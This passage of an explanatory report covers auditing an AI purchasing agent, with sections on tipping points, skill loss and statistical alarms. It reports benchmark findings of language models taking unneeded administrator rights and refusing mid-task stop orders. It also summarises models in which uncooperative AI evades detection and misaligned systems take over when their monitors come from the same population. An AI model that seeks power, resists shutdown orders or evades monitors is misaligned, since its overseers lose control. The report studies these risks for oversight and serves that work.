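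An auditor can get that evidence by testing the screener's rejections on the managers. Suppose the screener rejects 300 proposals a year. The auditor draws 40 of them at random, mixes them with proposals that the screener referred, and asks the managers to vote without knowing which are which. If they approve 14 of the 40, then about 105 of the year's rejected proposals would have passed if the managers had seen them, though with a sample this small the true number could be from about 65 to 150. If they approve none, the screener has been saving them work with very little effect on which proposals pass, although its effect could grow after the next update.

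### Do models take permissions they don't need?

The committee gave the agent control of the supplier list, but an agent might also take control that nobody gave it. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether language models do this when they administer a Linux computer. They define power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. For example, a model asked to create an account that can only read log files might also give itself full administrator rights.

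The seven models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and Grok 4 and its faster version. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The four conditions were no extra message, a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of the tests, a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and both messages together. Each model did ten runs per condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

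One of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged all the records, including its own, and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82 percent. People reviewed all 51 and agreed on 40. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate ranged from zero for the faster Grok to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five between 0.28 and 1.54 percent.

The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. The judge flagged 1 percent of tasks with the threat alone, and about 2 percent in each of the other conditions. Difficulty seemed to matter more. The judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1 percent of those that took five or fewer.

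Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for over half of the estimated cases, and Azarm and colleagues think some of these resulted from confusion. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes began one unasked, guessing at the instructions. Such confusion matters when judging whether models want power, but it matters less to the hospital group, because an agent that starts vetting suppliers by mistake still decides who gets onto the list.

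The low rates also depend on how many cases the judge missed. The correction is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share of tasks the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks it correctly passed, and q₁ is the share of real cases it caught. With p at 0.0182, q₀ at 0.996 and q₁ at 1, the overall rate is 1.43 percent, which is just the 40 confirmed cases divided by 2,800. If the judge caught only half the real cases, the rate would be about 2.9 percent.

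Azarm and colleagues set q₁ to 1 because they checked a random 51 of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, and then some more, and found no missed cases. But 51 checks with no misses are still compatible with up to about 6 percent of the unflagged tasks, or some 160, being missed cases. They don't say how many more they checked, so it is hard to know how much lower that limit should be. In a separate experiment, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which a model had been told to seek power, but those cases were presumably easier to spot than a model quietly giving itself one extra permission.

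The most important limitation for an auditor interested in permissions is that the researchers tuned the judge not to flag unneeded administrator rights when using them was standard practice. This avoids false alarms over habits that human administrators share, but it leaves out some of the behaviour that least privilege is meant to prevent. The average score for unneeded autonomy, the category that includes extra privileges, was only 0.27 percent. The category scores are best treated as a ranking, because the score for changing the environment, 2.38 percent, is higher than the overall rate that should include it.

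The benchmark also tested whether models would stop when told to. Partway through some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work, and included a code mentioned in its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as ordinary user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and requested a signed message, which the system could not provide. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. Rejecting an unexpected message may be good judgment, since attackers send such messages too. But an organisation that plans to take back a step from its agent should check beforehand that the agent will accept the order, or that someone can cut off its access without its cooperation.

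Azarm and colleagues say it remains to be explored how well these results carry over to long deployments. They suggest tests lasting days or weeks, in which small gains in control could build up. The environment was realistic in that the models had a working computer and could run any command, but all runs used the same ten tasks in the same order. The seven models also have newer successors, which may behave differently.

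If the overall rate of 1.43 percent applied to the purchasing agent's 5,000 monthly orders, there would be about 70 cases a month. There is no evidence that it does, since buying catheters offers different opportunities from running a Linux computer. The hospital group can get better evidence by applying the benchmark's method to its own logs, which means listing the minimum permissions each kind of task needs and counting how often the agent uses more. The agent could control a bottleneck even if this rate were zero, because people may have given it that control.

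### What banks and their regulators do

Financial regulators already monitor who supplies critical services, and have begun to extend this to AI. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions and lists indicators that largely overlap with the auditor's four records.

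| What the authorities want to know | Suggested indicators | What authorities were doing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on outside AI | Share of AI applications that third parties provide | Many ask about this in surveys |
| Which services are critical | Registers of critical AI services, banks' recovery plans | A few ask, mostly relying on firms' own ratings |
| How concentrated supply is | Number of critical services that rely on one supplier or connected suppliers, market shares | Several look at which suppliers firms use most |
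| Whether firms could switch | Cost and time of switching, number of competing suppliers | Little sign of in-depth work |

The board also suggests counting the systemically important banks whose critical operations rely on outside AI, and measuring the share of the sector's assets they hold.

Some of the best public figures come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board summarises. Third parties implemented 17 percent of AI use cases in UK financial services in 2022 and 33 percent in 2024. The top three suppliers of AI models accounted for 18 percent of all the model suppliers that firms named in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. The top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

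These figures show growing reliance on a few suppliers, but they don't show a bottleneck. A bank could use a leading model for everything and still be able to switch to another in a week, while a small supplier's only customer might be unable to replace it. The firms rated only about 16 percent of their third-party AI uses as highly material. If third parties provide a third of all uses, then by the firms' own ratings roughly 5 percent of all uses are both external and highly material.

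The authorities admit to large gaps in their data. They lack common definitions, so when banks adapt a model from outside, some call it third-party and others call it internal. Fewer than half of the authorities collect monitoring data every year, and none do so more often. Many surveys are voluntary, so the firms that answer may not be typical. AI suppliers often fall outside the authorities' powers, and the surveys generally don't include them.

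The suppliers' own suppliers are even harder to see. The board describes five layers in the supply chain for generative AI: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Two banks may buy applications from different companies and still rely on the same model, cloud and chipmaker. Some technology companies now operate in several layers at once, which can make their products cheaper and faster but also harder to leave. A bank depends less on a model's developer if it can download the model and run it on its own machines, because it can keep using the model if the developer closes.

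Outages provide some evidence that many firms can rely on one supplier without any authority recording it. In a working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to trade, though it doesn't show that they had no substitute. The board says direct measures of how AI models interact in markets are not available.

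The European Union has gone further than surveys with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers information technology services to financial firms, including AI. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for such services. Before contracting for a service that supports a critical function, they must assess concentration risk. They must also consider whether long chains of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

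The contract for a critical service must include an exit strategy, with a transition period in which the supplier keeps working while the firm moves to another supplier or takes the work back in-house. The firm must also be able to get its data back in a usable format if the supplier goes bankrupt or the contract ends.

DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors designate a supplier as critical for the whole sector and oversee it directly. The supervisors consider how much damage its failure would do, how important its customers are, how far critical functions rely on it, even through subcontractors, and how easily firms could replace it. Replacement can be hard because there are few real alternatives, or because moving the data and work would be slow, expensive or risky.

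The supervisors began with data from the firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that they designated 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

A register of contracts does not fully show how firms use AI. The Financial Stability Board says that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract with the developer. If a bank's programmers download a free model and build it into a lending tool, the model may not appear in the register, even if forty other banks have done the same and share its faults. Even when there is a contract, an entry for cloud computing may not show which decisions an AI system makes on that cloud. The board suggests recording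 how far AI systems make decisions automatically, but the monitoring it describes focuses mainly on suppliers.

The hospital group could borrow most of DORA's approach. It could identify its suppliers and their subcontractors, estimate how long each would take to replace, and negotiate a six-month transition with the company that provides the agent. If that company raised its prices, the group could move to a rival. But the rival's agent would probably take over the vetting as well, so an AI system would still control the list. To give the list back to a committee, the group would need people who still know how to judge a supplier.

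## Can a tipping point be recognised before it is crossed?

A hospital group that has lost the people who can judge a supplier can train new ones, as long as someone is left to teach them. If no one is left, the loss can persist after the agent that caused it is gone. An auditor would want to know about such a tipping point before the group reached it. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs of tipping points in lakes, forests and sea ice, and an auditor can borrow their methods, though these have a mixed record.

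### An office with two stable states

Before the purchasing office used the agent, its 14 buyers placed 250 orders a day by hand, or about 18 each. Suppose buyers will put up with 20 a day. Above that load, one buyer quits each month and no recruit stays. At 20 or fewer, the group can fill one empty post a month. Three of the buyers would stay whatever happened.

If one buyer leaves, the other 13 have 19.2 orders each, and the group fills the post within a month. If two leave at once, the other 12 have 20.8 each, so another quits. The remaining 11 then have 22.7 each, and the departures continue until only three buyers are left. This is feedback, because each departure helps to cause the next. At 250 orders a day the office therefore has two stable states, 14 buyers and three buyers, with the dividing line at 12.5.

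Now suppose nobody leaves but the number of orders slowly rises. Fourteen buyers can cope with 280 orders a day, but above that the first one quits and the office collapses. Going back to 250 orders would not help, since the three remaining buyers would have 83 each. Recruits would stay only if orders fell to 60 a day. The gap between the order levels at which the office collapses and recovers is an example of *hysteresis*.

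An AI agent can take an office across the dividing line without anyone noticing. While the agent places the orders, the three buyers have an easy job. If the group then switches the agent off, the three buyers have to place 250 orders themselves, and the office is in its lower state from the first morning.

### Three ways to tip

The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) separates three kinds of tipping, which differ in the warning they give.

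| Kind of tipping | In the purchasing office | Does recovery slow down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A slowly moving condition removes the good state (bifurcation tipping) | Orders creep above 280 a day | Often |
| A random shock pushes people out of a good state that still exists (noise tipping) | Two buyers leave in the same week | Not necessarily |
| Conditions change too fast for people to follow (rate tipping) | Orders jump by 100 in a month | Not reliably |

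The last kind can happen even when the new conditions are sustainable. Suppose the board will pay for as many buyers as the office needs, and orders rise from 250 to 350 a day. Eighteen buyers could handle 350 orders a day, at 19.4 each. If the daily total rises by 10 each month, the group can keep up by hiring one buyer a month. If it rises by 100 in a single month, the 14 current buyers have 25 orders each and start quitting before the group can recruit.

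This simple office's recovery would not slow down even in the first case, because it replaces a lost buyer in a month whether it has 200 orders a day or 259. Its margin, the number of buyers it can lose at once and still recover, shrinks from four at 200 orders a day to one at 250 and none above 260. An auditor who knows how the office works can calculate this margin directly. Statistical warning signs are for the more common situation where nobody knows where the dividing line is.

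### Critical slowing down

In a more realistic office, recruits would become harder to keep as the load approached 20, so each vacancy would take longer to fill. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) illustrates stability with a ball on a curved surface, where the wells are stable states. As a well becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after a push.

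If the recovery rate is r, a small disturbance shrinks to a fraction exp(−r·t) of its size after time t. This also determines the autocorrelation, which is how strongly one reading resembles the next:

autocorrelation = exp(−r·t)

variance ∝ 1 / (1 − autocorrelation²)

Here t is the time between readings, such as a count of unplaced orders every Friday. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a week, the time the office takes to get over half of a disturbance rises from 1.4 weeks to 6.9. The weekly autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90 and the variance grows about 3.5-fold, because each new disturbance adds to old ones that haven't faded. *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) describes this as fluctuations becoming larger and lasting longer.

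The variance formula assumes one disturbance a week, of the same typical size throughout. If disturbances arrive continuously, the variance is proportional to 1/r and grows fivefold. If the agent also makes the disturbances smaller, for instance by smoothing the flow of orders, the variance could stay level while recovery slows.

A steady trend can cause the opposite mistake, a false alarm. If the hospitals are growing, the Friday backlog may rise for months, and successive readings will resemble each other even though the office recovers as fast as ever. Analysts therefore remove the trend first. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* describes detrended fluctuation analysis, which reduces false alarms from slow drift by removing local trends and measuring correlations over periods longer than the gap between successive readings.

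### How many readings does it take?

The number of readings needed depends on how far recovery has slowed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise in autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.90, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 57 weekly readings from before the change and 57 from after it, by the usual approximation for long series. If the recovery rate r had fallen only from 0.5 to 0.3, she would need about 370 from each period, or about seven years' worth. The purchasing agent failed after 18 months, which would have given her only about 78 weekly readings in total, too few in either case.

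Taking readings daily instead of weekly would shorten the first of these waits only from 57 weeks to about 48, because the auditor still has to watch the office recover from many disturbances, and more frequent readings don't make it recover faster.

The calculation also assumes that the office stays at the slower rate while the auditor collects her readings, but an office approaching a tipping point would not. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes experiments on a laboratory system in which heat and sound can reinforce each other until the sound becomes violent. The faster the researchers changed the conditions, the less warning they got.

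A quicker approach is to disturb the office on purpose. The auditor could switch the agent off for one afternoon every quarter and time how long the staff take to clear the backlog. If they take two days in spring and six in autumn, she has a direct sign that recovery is slowing, without waiting a year. The slowdown could still have another cause, such as two of the buyers being on holiday in autumn.

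### Hits, misses and false alarms

The method has worked best in controlled experiments. In the heat-and-sound experiments, the signals appeared before the transition, and the researchers found no false warnings in runs that did not reach it. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* cites work on a living system whose recovery rate reflected its distance from a tipping point, and research that found slowing before abrupt climate changes.

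Warning signals have a worse record outside the laboratory. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports finding no such signal before seizures. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal gave no actionable warning of honey bee colony collapse. The bee paper also cites studies in which the signals had limited use on lake data and falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice.

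Some of these failures occur because a system can shift abruptly without slowing down first, or slow down without shifting. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviewed the field and found that the best examples have a slowing followed by a rapid shift, with a bifurcation causing both.

The hospital group's review team shows that recovery can slow without a tipping point. As arrivals approached the team's limit of 50 orders a day, it needed weeks instead of days to clear a surge. But if the group cut the inflow back to 40, the team would clear the backlog and return to its original state. An auditor who saw recovery slow down would have reason to worry about the team's workload, but not to expect permanent damage.

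Researchers can also overrate the method by studying only systems that collapsed. A system may tip because a chance run of shocks pushes it in one direction. During such a run, its readings drift further from normal and resemble one another. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* warns that these chance trajectories can produce the same statistical patterns as critical slowing down, even though the system was never becoming less stable. Someone who examined only purchasing offices that had collapsed would probably find "warnings" in many of them, so they would also need to look at offices that had survived.

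Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that people who propose warning signs rarely estimate how often those signs will be wrong. When Boettiger and Hastings did so for common indicators, they found high error rates even under favourable assumptions. An indicator based on a model of the particular system did better, which is a reason to find out how an office works before computing statistics about it.

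### The enrichment paradox

A model of this kind exists for skills that people lose by delegating to AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, published in March, describe a population with two numbers between 0 and 1. H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again. People forget at rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, delegation spreads when the AI's capability K is higher than people's own, and when other people are delegating.

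For any K below 1, the equations have two stable states, one in which people keep all their capability and delegate nothing, and another in which they delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. The second state is stable however good or bad the AI is. This produces hysteresis, as in the purchasing office, so people who have delegated everything would not take the work back just because the AI got somewhat worse.

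Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation and a 5 percent chance at each step that the AI would be unavailable. People started with a capability of about 0.8 and ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. Their final capability was 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when it was 0.90 and 0.045 when it was 0.95. Capability fell most steeply around a K of 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. The "paradox" is that a better AI leaves people worse off, just as richer food supplies can destabilise predators and their prey in a well-known ecological model.

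They also tested compulsory practice with K at 0.9. Without it, people's capability ended at 0.159. Doing 20 percent of tasks without AI raised this to 0.305, or 92 percent more, but these people still lost more than 60 percent of the capability they started with. Only 40 percent practice left people above one half, at 0.528. When the AI was unavailable in a quarter of all steps, people ended at 0.346, compared with 0.127 if it never failed. The direction of these results follows from the first equation, in which people learn only by doing tasks themselves, but their sizes depend on the rates.

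Delegating one skill to an AI might leave people time to develop another. In an extended version with two skills, Park and colleagues found that this helps while the AI is good at the first skill and poor at the second, but that people lose both skills once the AI is good at both.

### How well do the data support it?

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate, β, in each of four domains from a single observation in that domain. For endoscopy, they used the Polish study's relative fall of 21 percent in 12 weeks, which gives β = −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. Some rate will exactly fit any fall over any period, so, as they acknowledge, the fit is not evidence for the equations.

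Some of the inputs are also rough. In the aviation study, 38 percent of pilots failed a test, and the model treats this as a 38 percent loss of capability. One of the four rates is per session, one is per week and two are per month. Park and colleagues say the rates span a factor of about 25, but in a common unit the endoscopy rate is more than 40 times the aviation rate.

The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. It uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation to AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so these students had hardly any access to the kind of AI the paper is about. A country's internet use also rises with many other things that affect schools. Park and colleagues say the data can't establish causation.

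The model fits the 102 scores closely with only three parameters. On a criterion that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it gets 521 and two rival models get 541 and 547. But three parameters shared by all countries can't by themselves produce different scores for Finland and Indonesia in 2003, so the model presumably starts each country at its observed score. If those 15 starting values counted as parameters, they would add about 69 to the model's result and put it last. The data also can't show whether there is a threshold, because no country's scores collapsed and they only declined gradually or rose a little.

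### Where does the 0.85 come from?

The threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation. In the equations, the state of full capability becomes unstable only when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, which pushes some of the simulated people over the dividing line early.

How good an AI has to be to tip a population also depends on the population's initial skills and habits, even without noise. In the equations, with the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, and 0.5 for both γ and δ), people who start with a capability of 0.8 and a tenth of their tasks delegated, as in the simulation, reach full capability if K is 0.7. If K is 0.8, their capability climbs to about 0.85 and then collapses, because delegation grows faster than they learn. But people who start with a capability of 0.95 and only 2 percent of their tasks delegated keep their capability even when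 K is 0.9.

The simulation also has a parameter for scope, the share of cognitive tasks the AI can do, which is 0.7 by default, but the equations don't include it. Park and colleagues use scope to explain why calculators did no great harm, since calculators excel only at a very narrow range of tasks. They report that the threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary the parameters, but these figures come from an earlier set of runs with different baseline values.

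### Could people recover?

Park and colleagues call the dependent state practically irreversible. They give the timescale for recovery as 1/(αε), which is 100/α, and conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. The equations don't support this scale. If people stop delegating, D is 0 and the first equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

The time to get from H = 0 to H = 0.5 is then

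T = (1/α) · ln(0.51 / (0.5 × 0.01)) / 1.01 ≈ 4.6/α

The longer estimate is based on how fast people learn at the very start. But they learn faster once they know a little, so recovery speeds up.

How long 4.6/α lasts depends on the learning rate, for which the paper uses three different values.

| Learning rate α | Where the paper uses it | Time from 0 to 0.5 (4.6/α) | Stated scale (100/α) |
|---|---|---|---|
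| 1.0 | Fits to the four domains | About 5 sessions, weeks or months | 100 |
| 0.05 | Simulations | 92 steps | 2,000 steps |
| 0.013 | School data | About 350 years, if the unit is a year | 7,700 years |

At the simulation's rate, people who delegated everything would take about 154 steps to fall from full capability to 1 percent. After they stopped delegating, they would need about 92 steps to rise from nothing to one half and 182 to reach 99 percent. Recovery would be slow, but not much slower than the loss. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which the equation yields if people start at 1 percent.

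The description "near-irreversible" is therefore accurate only if people learn very slowly. The only low estimate of α comes from the school data and describes how national test scores respond to internet use. A hospital group would do better to measure how fast its own buyers relearn. If they could recover half of their lost skill in five weeks, the main obstacle would be persuading managers to switch the agent off for that long. In the model, too, people recover only if they stop delegating, and nobody learns at full delegation.

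The equations could understate how hard recovery is, because they treat capability as a single quantity, with ε standing for schools, manuals and everything else that lets beginners start. If the purchasing office has lost its trainers and nobody wrote down how to check a catheter supplier, ε could be close to zero. Recovery time rises only gradually as ε falls, but at zero nobody can begin.

### Models of AI systems that build AI

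EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has modelled whether people could lose control of the AI systems themselves. It models the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. Some of this labour is uncooperative, which roughly means that a good enough later audit would flag it and that it tends to produce more uncooperative labour. Cooperative systems also produce some uncooperative ones by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers find and fix part of the problem.

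A simplified version shows how these pieces fit together. If human labour is negligible, both kinds of AI spread equally well, and developers turn everything they fix into cooperative work, the uncooperative share settles at

q = (1 − O)k / (O + (1 − O)k)

Here k is the leakage and O is the share of uncooperative behaviour that developers have fixed. With k at 5 percent, q is 5 percent when O is one half, 17 percent when O is a fifth and 31 percent when O is a tenth. As oversight weakens, q rises steeply but without a jump.

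In the full model, uncooperative systems also work on evading detection, which lowers O. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and settles near 25 percent. It passes 10 percent, the level EleutherAI treats as high-risk, about 1.4 years after AI labour draws level with human labour. Changing only the starting share doesn't change where it settles, so the model has one long-run state at these settings rather than two. There is also no moment at which people hand over control. EleutherAI points out that the change is gradual because the model holds the rates constant, and that a sudden rise in leakage would cause an abrupt failure.

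EleutherAI also tested whether observed misbehaviour could work as a warning. It drew many sets of plausible parameters and counted a run as good if the uncooperative share stayed under the 10 percent line. Overall, 35 percent of runs were good. Among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, 60 percent were good, compared with 29 percent of runs where it was higher. When AI labour reached five times human labour, the same check gave 79 and 22 percent. But for every good run there was a bad run whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's, so low observed misbehaviour could not establish that a run was good.

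These figures depend on weak evidence about the parameters. If leakage were half the estimate, or monitoring effort were three times as great, the share would stay under 10 percent. EleutherAI also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it did, the share would settle at about 1.5 percent.

### How much do AI systems still need people?

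Two theoretical papers from November 2026 look at dependence in the other direction, at what AI systems would lose if people stopped supporting them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when people can stay at least as well off as they were before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence θ is the fraction of its output that it could keep up without human cooperation. The AI would then give up at most a share 1 − θ to secure that cooperation. Unless people can also impose costs on the AI, an exchange that benefits both sides is possible only if

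θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where x̄ is the share that keeps human labour and institutions going and x_h is the share people need to be as well off as before.

In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, x_h is 0.25 if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. If x̄ is below 0.25, the exchange can work until the AI could maintain 75 percent of its output without people. The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. Even below the 75 percent limit, people may get a bad deal if the AI has most of the bargaining power.

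Mohseni also derives a tipping point among AI systems. Suppose aligned systems leave people a share x_a of resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more resources spread faster. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability q₀ and take away a fraction σ of its resources. If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, they become less reliable as misaligned systems spread, and the tipping point is

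z† = 1 − x_a / (σq₀)

With x_a at 0.2, σ at 0.5 and q₀ at 0.8, the tipping point is 50 percent. Misaligned systems die out below that share and take over above it. If detection falls to 0.5, the tipping point drops to 20 percent, and at 0.4 there is no safe level. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. The hospital group could apply this on a small scale by not using copies of the same model as both agent and reviewer.

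Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related threshold through natural selection. In their model, families of AI systems occasionally suffer a failure that hits all their copies at once, and people help to restore them. If people restore helpful systems first, being helpful works as a kind of insurance. With perfect targeting and no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

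f = p/c − (1 − p) · h_A/h_H

between limits of 0 and 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, c is the cost of being helpful, h_A is how well the systems can restore themselves and h_H is how well people can restore them. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, f is 20 percent when the systems can't restore themselves at all. It falls to 10 percent when h_A/h_H is 0.1 and to zero at about 0.20. Selection can therefore stop favouring helpfulness while people are still five times as good at restoring the systems as the systems are themselves.

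This ratio can rise without any advance in technology. If the number of AI systems doubles while the same people look after them, each system gets half as much human help, and a ratio of 0.1 becomes 0.2. The decline in f is gradual if the systems don't have to devote resources to becoming able to restore themselves. If they do, helpfulness disappears abruptly once using resources this way yields more than using them to earn human help.

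Chance can also decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times with the same parameters and starting point, varying only when the failures happened. In 52 percent of runs, the AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one run that ended the opposite way, there were fewer early failures, so the AI population grew before people had built up enough capacity to influence it. An observer could not have told the two kinds of run apart before the first failure.

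Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and power, still requires people. A rule that halts AI systems once they become capable would work less well, because it gives them a reason to hide what they can do. At the hospital group, an auditor could count how often the purchasing agent needs a person to restart it, correct its data or renew its access. If the count fell from 40 times a month to three, the engineers would call it progress, and they might be right, but the models are a reason to also check whether anyone could still stop the agent by withholding that help.

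### Has anyone observed one?

None of these models is based on an observed tipping point in an AI deployment. Park and colleagues call their threshold a hypothesis. They say that current evidence supports the rates of decline but not the two stable states or the threshold. EleutherAI's model uses rough estimates as inputs, and the two November papers are theoretical.

The field studies of dependence don't show a tipping point either. In the colonoscopy studies, the only significant decline was among doctors who still used AI on other days, so we can't tell whether it would have lasted if they had stopped using AI.

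Park and colleagues also propose measuring K by dividing an AI's benchmark score by an expert's. The average over four tests is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. But scoring 96 percent as high as an expert on these tests doesn't mean that an AI can do 96 percent of a buyer's job. If benchmark scores were the right measure, many users would have been beyond the threshold for more than two years, and researchers could look for the collapse now.

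A direct test would need many similar offices. Some could switch off their agents after six months, others after 12, 18 or 24, each for a few unimportant goods and for long enough to see whether staff recovered. If offices that stopped after 12 months were back to normal within three months, and those that stopped after 18 months were still getting worse a year later, the tipping point would lie between 12 and 18 months. A single office can't locate its own tipping point by experiment without crossing it.

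## How can readings taken over time be turned into an alarm?

An office that can't tell where its tipping point is can still decide in advance which readings should make someone act. Otherwise, managers at the hospital group could watch suppliers leave and buyers retire for 18 months and do nothing, because no single month looks alarming.

### From record to decision

An alarm needs a record of what happened, an indicator calculated from it, someone who sees the indicator, and a threshold at which a named person must act. The hospital group might set up one alarm for each of the five properties, with these invented thresholds.

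| Property | Record | Indicator | Alarm threshold | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Quotes from a monthly sample of suppliers | Suppliers able to deliver within a week | Below 40 | Purchasing director |
| Dependence | Results of a quarterly withdrawal test | Orders staff can place by hand in a day | Below 125 | Chief operating officer |
| Slack | Stock counts | Days until the scarcest essential item runs out | Below 7 | Head of supplies |
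| Bottlenecks | The agent's permissions | Steps that only the agent decides | Any new one | Board |
| Tipping points | Staff register | People who can train a new buyer | Below 2 | Head of personnel |

Any part of this can fail. The agent's log lists the orders it placed but not the suppliers that stopped bidding, so the group has to collect the quotes separately. If only the purchasing director sees the supplier count, and her budget depends on the agent's savings, she has a reason to wait another month, so the auditor should see it too. A threshold also achieves little if the policy only requires managers to "consider" the matter. The group could add a default that revokes the agent's permission to remove suppliers from the list if the director hasn't responded within two weeks.

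### Slow drift and the cumulative sum

A fixed limit works well for the number of trainers, which doesn't vary by chance, but many other indicators go up and down every week. Boudreaux says in the interview with RAND that the trend over time matters most, and a limit on single readings is poor at detecting trends.

Suppose the group's rules require a second quote on about 400 orders a week, but let the agent skip it when an order is urgent. The agent normally skips an average of 40 a week, with a standard deviation of 8. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count reaches three standard deviations above the average, or 64 skips in this case. If nothing changes, a count that high occurs by chance about once in 740 weeks.

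The agent then starts treating slightly more orders as urgent, and the average weekly count rises by one standard deviation, to 48. Each skipped quote is still within the rules. The chance that the count exceeds 64 in a given week is only 2.3 percent, so the group would wait 44 weeks on average for the alarm. The alarm is slow because it depends only on the current week's count, and not on earlier weeks when the count was a little high.

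The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds those small excesses together:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − target − k)

Here x(t) is this week's reading and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the shift the group wants to detect. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of good weeks can't offset later bad ones. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and five standard deviations for h, so the group would use k = 4 and h = 40.

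| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders without a second quote | 47 | 36 | 58 | 53 | 41 | 60 | 43 | 46 | 42 | 57 |
| Cumulative sum S | 3 | 0 | 14 | 23 | 20 | 36 | 35 | 37 | 35 | 48 |

The alarm goes off in week 10, although no single week's reading came near 64. The sum was last at zero in week 2, so the change probably began around week 3, and the investigator can look at the weeks from then on. The readings in those weeks average 50. For something that should not fall, such as the number of usable suppliers, the group would subtract each reading from the target instead.

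The textbook averages below show how the two tests compare. Shifts are in standard deviations and delays are in readings.

| Lasting shift | Limit at three standard deviations | Cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 740 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster and gives slightly fewer false alarms. The limit detects a jump of three standard deviations a little faster, so it makes sense to run both.

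These averages assume that the readings are independent and that the group knows the normal level and spread. If one bad week makes another more likely, as with a backlog of orders, false alarms become more common and the group needs a higher h. The target also has to stay fixed. If the group reset it every quarter to the previous quarter's average, a count that rose by one each quarter would always look nearly normal, even after rising from 40 to 56 over four years.

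### Monitors for single runs

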